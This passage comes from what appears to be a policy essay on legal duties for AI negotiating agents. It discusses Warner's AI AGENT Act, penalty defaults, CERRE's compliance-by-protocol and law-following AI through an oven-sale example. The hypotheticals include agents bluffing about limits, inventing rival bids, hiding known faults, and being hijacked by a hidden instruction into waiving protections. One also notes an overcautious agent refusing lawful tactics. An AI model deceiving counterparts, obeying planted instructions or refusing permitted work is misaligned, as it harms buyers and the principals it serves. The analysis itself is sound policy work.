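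A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia deals with a similar problem on large online platforms. His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the June draft, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The draft would let platforms set reasonable thresholds and charge agents that exceed them, as long as the fees are proportionate to the platform's cost and risk. These rules cover website access, but a dealer could handle negotiation the same way, with one conversation per verified buyer and a short automatic reply to everyone else.

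Kern (2026) interviewed Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells automated negotiation to car buyers, for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*. Shefska argues that a dealership that gives human shoppers a written price should need a compelling reason to withhold it from an authorized agent. He does not think the law should make every business negotiate with every agent, and he accepts that businesses need to verify whom an agent represents. CarEdge would profit from the rule he proposes, but the rule is more workable than a duty to bargain with everyone, because a dealer can comply by treating a buyer's agent as it would treat the buyer.

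### When proof would expose confidential data

If the *Truitt* rule on proving an inability to pay applied to the oven sale, a dealer whose agent claimed the sale would lose money might have to produce its invoices. The invoices would reveal the dealer's suppliers and what it pays them, and a competitor could pose as a buyer to get that information. Proving that a $9,000 bid was genuine would reveal another restaurant's involvement without its consent.

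Labor law also lets parties keep some information confidential. In *Detroit Edison* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company did not have to give a union its aptitude tests, or reveal employees' scores without their consent. An online marketplace could act like New Zealand's independent reviewers by having its own software read the invoices and report to the owner only whether the agent's claim was true. The software should check only claims the agent has made, or buyers could use it to work out the dealer's costs. The marketplace would also need to confirm that the invoices were genuine, perhaps by asking the supplier, since a language model can easily produce a convincing fake.

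This is too elaborate for most sales. A simpler default would let the agent use a fact to justify a price only if the principal is willing to have someone check that fact. This conflicts somewhat with the duty to explain, because the agent will prefer reasons that need no support. The other party would then hear fewer false claims but also learn less.

### Ayres and Gertner on default rules

Contract scholars traditionally advised courts to fill a gap in a contract with the rule most parties would have chosen, which saves people the trouble of writing it down. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that this can be a mistake when one party knows more than the other. They proposed that the law sometimes use a "penalty default", a rule the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal information to avoid the rule.

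One of their examples is the deposit a home buyer forfeits by backing out, which the seller and the broker may both want. Brokers know this happens, but many sellers never think about it. If the default gives the money to the broker, the broker has no reason to mention the issue. If it goes to the seller instead, a broker who wants a share has to bring it up, and the seller learns about it before signing.

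The dealer is in the broker's position because it knows whether its agent bluffs, and the owner doesn't know. Suppose the law treated "I cannot go below $8,500" as a statement of fact unless the dealer had warned the owner beforehand that its agent may overstate its limits. A dealer that wanted its agent to bluff would then have to give that warning. Disclosure of faults could work the same way. If the default were that the oven has no faults the dealer knows of, a dealer that knew of a bad burner would have to mention it.

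A penalty default works only if the other side sees the opt-out, so a warning buried in the terms of sale shouldn't count. Most of today's AI defaults don't meet this condition, because the dealer can change them in private instructions. The traditional argument for choosing the default most parties would want is that it saves drafting work. That argument is weak here, because changing an agent's default takes only one sentence.

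### Who should be able to waive what?

Ayres and Gertner accept that some rules should be mandatory, to protect either a party to the contract or people outside it. A ban on false statements of fact protects both, since lies hurt the owner and honest dealers who lose sales to liars. Even sophisticated firms can't waive it completely. In *ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), a Delaware court accepted that a buyer could agree not to rely on statements outside the contract, but it would not let a seller escape liability for deliberate lies in the contract.

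The dealer alone shouldn't be able to cancel a duty that exists for the owner's benefit, though it can openly limit what the duty involves. If the dealer advertises a fixed price, the two sides have little to discuss. If it says it hasn't tested the oven, the owner knows to test the oven or offer less.

The owner could reasonably give up explanations in return for a quick answer, or accept the risk of faults neither side knows about in return for a lower price. It makes less sense to let the owner waive disclosure of faults the dealer knows about, because the owner can't put a price on a fault nobody has mentioned.

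Waiver becomes riskier if the owner's AI agent can agree to it, since a message with a hidden instruction might make the agent give up all the owner's protections. European consumer law raises a similar question because it requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that they are committing to pay. Whether an agent can do this for them is unresolved, according to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE. A cautious rule would recognize only waivers that the owner had approved in advance.

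### A duty owed only to humans?

The more demanding duties should arguably apply only to human counterparts, because people tire, miss things and lose time when talks drag on, whereas an AI agent can check a claim or contact 50 other dealers with almost no effort. But the dealer's agent often can't tell whether it is talking to a person or an AI. The restaurant owner might write the first message, let an assistant draft the next three and then take over again. Treating people better than agents would also give buyers' agents a reason to pretend to be human.

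The more basic problem is that every agent acts for a person or firm, who bears the loss. If an owner sends an agent to buy an oven and it turns out to be faulty, the owner is still the one left with it.

Agents may at least become easier to recognize. According to Kern's interview, Sierra and Meta have announced a Personal Agent Protocol that would let businesses identify authorized agents. CERRE's paper suggests finer distinctions, such as between an agent that needs the consumer's confirmation at every step and one that buys on its own.

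A simpler rule would have the agent owe honesty and disclosure to everyone and vary only the process duties. The agent could explain its price in plain language to a counterpart that says it is a person, and send structured data to one that says it is an agent. A buyer would then gain very little by lying about which it is. Another option is to give consumers more protection than firms, as the law already does in many areas, but the restaurant owner would count as a firm.

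### Loyalty to the principal

Every duty to a counterpart limits what an agent can do for its own side. Such a duty could conflict with Senator Warner's bill, under which AI agents would act "with a duty of loyalty to their user", according to a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The bill would let people use agents of their choice on large platforms, which the June draft defines as those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month.

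The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would bar an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records for the user. Nobody, including the user, could waive these duties.

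Suppose the restaurant owner buys the oven through such a platform and tells an agent to say, falsely, that another dealer has offered one for $7,000. An agent that refuses is acting against the user's directions, and the draft has no general exception for honesty toward sellers. Under the ordinary law of agency, by contrast, agents need to follow only *lawful* instructions. Adding the word "lawful" to the draft would resolve much of the conflict.

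The draft gives sellers some protection. A platform could exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission would have to propose ways to protect businesses from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by users' agents. But these provisions deal with misconduct after the fact and don't specify how the agent should treat the dealer.

Generosity could also be a problem. In Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, 凤凰网 reports, some cooperative agents accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. The principals might have approved, since they were colleagues. But an agent that gave up its principal's money to benefit strangers could be breaching its duty of loyalty, which is a good reason to leave fair splits out of the default and let principals opt in.

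Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone could yet enforce such duties. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that there are no reliable records of why an agent acted. She adds that an agent's honest misunderstanding of what its user wants may be hard to distinguish from favoritism toward its provider. The lack of records is also a problem for duties toward counterparts if they depend on the agent's motives, but it matters less for rules about what the agent wrote.

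Senator Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 5051 on July 21, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed it. The firm noted that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

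### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues offer a different answer to the loyalty problem. They argue that legal duties should apply directly to AI agents, that agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal orders. Older proposals of this kind involved translating laws into computer code. They think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read and apply laws written in ordinary language.

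A law-following agent would refuse to invent the $7,000 offer even if its user insisted. But it would behave only as well as the applicable law requires. The same model might reveal the burner when it sells for a French dealer and keep quiet when it sells for an English one. It could also stall the English dealer's buyers, as long as it said nothing false. The agent would have to work out which country's law governs the sale and how a court would apply a phrase such as "legitimately unaware". If it were too cautious, it might refuse tactics that its principal could lawfully use.

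O'Keefe and colleagues make their main claim about high-stakes settings such as government, and about core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They didn't design the proposal for bargaining, where it fits clear prohibitions, like the one on fraud, better than open-ended duties of good faith.

### Rules in the messages themselves

CERRE's paper argues that European consumer law assumes a human buyer. Its disclosure rules, for example, allow for the limits of human attention, which AI agents don't share. The law protects people from manipulative web design, but offers no equivalent protection to the agents that act for them.

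The paper recommends "compliance by protocol", which means building legal requirements into the technical format that agents use to trade. An offer for the oven could have a required field for known faults, and no agent could accept the offer until the seller had filled in that field. It would then be easy to check whether the seller had answered, though the answer could still be false. A dealer that knew about a fault and entered "none" would be lying instead of staying silent, and even the honesty-only rule forbids lying.

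These proposals cover loyalty, obedience to existing law and consumer protection, but none creates a general duty for AI agents to bargain in good faith. Academics seem to have neglected the subject too. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed works, none of which mentions negotiation in its title. Anthropic's reported study of "negotiation norms" for models comes closer, but the company hasn't published any norms.

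### The case for adding nothing

The best argument against a new duty is that existing law already forbids the worst conduct, and AI agents make the rest easier to avoid. Fraud is illegal whoever commits it. If the dealer's agent is slow, rude or expensive, the owner's agent can try 50 other dealers in a minute. Cheap agents may also help people who could never afford a professional negotiator, a possibility the researcher Michelle Vaccaro raises in Colliander's account. A vague duty would give every disappointed buyer grounds to complain. It would also rely on guesses about a market that barely exists, and sellers could avoid it by using an agent based elsewhere.

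This argument is persuasive against importing commercial standards or a general duty to engage. It is less persuasive when facts are hidden, because comparing 50 dealers doesn't reveal which ovens have bad burners. The ban on fraud also doesn't deter much if buyers seldom find out that a rival bid was fake. Vaccaro also warns that the gap in bargaining power could grow if the best agents go mainly to people with the most resources, although a duty of honesty wouldn't close that gap either.

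Opponents of a new duty also have to accept some default. When the dealer's instructions don't mention the burner, the agent's training will largely determine whether it brings the burner up. If the law stays as it is, developers will make that choice.

CERRE's paper acknowledges that early rules could misjudge the technology but argues that waiting is riskier, because Europe regulated online platforms only after a few companies had come to dominate. That is a reason to act soon, though not necessarily by statute, since a legislature may take years to reverse a bad default that a developer can reverse within weeks.

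### Who could set the default?

Only a legislature or the courts can create a duty that binds every dealer and gives the owner a right to compensation. They are therefore the right bodies to ban false statements, which the law mostly does already, and to require disclosure of known faults where the law doesn't yet do so. Legislators could also create penalty defaults, such as treating a stated limit as a fact unless the dealer has given a warning.

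Developers can act faster and affect all their customers at once. They could prevent dealers from overriding the rule on recorded bids, and have the agent decline to state its limit unless told otherwise. But a dealer that wants an agent with looser rules can switch to a competing supplier or fine-tune an open model, and the owner has no way of knowing.

Marketplaces are best placed to set process rules because they see both sides of every conversation. They can verify buyers, limit the number of messages, require sellers to list faults in a dedicated field, and hold quoted prices open for a day. They can also suspend a dealer whose agent keeps mentioning bids that never existed. But a marketplace earns money from sellers, so it may be reluctant to lose a large one.

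Independent certification could make up for some of these weaknesses. Warner's draft would let the Federal Trade Commission recognize bodies that assess users' agents, provided that none gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform. These bodies would check how well an agent serves its user, but a similar body could test whether a seller's agent invents bids. The restaurant owner could then look for that body's seal before haggling.
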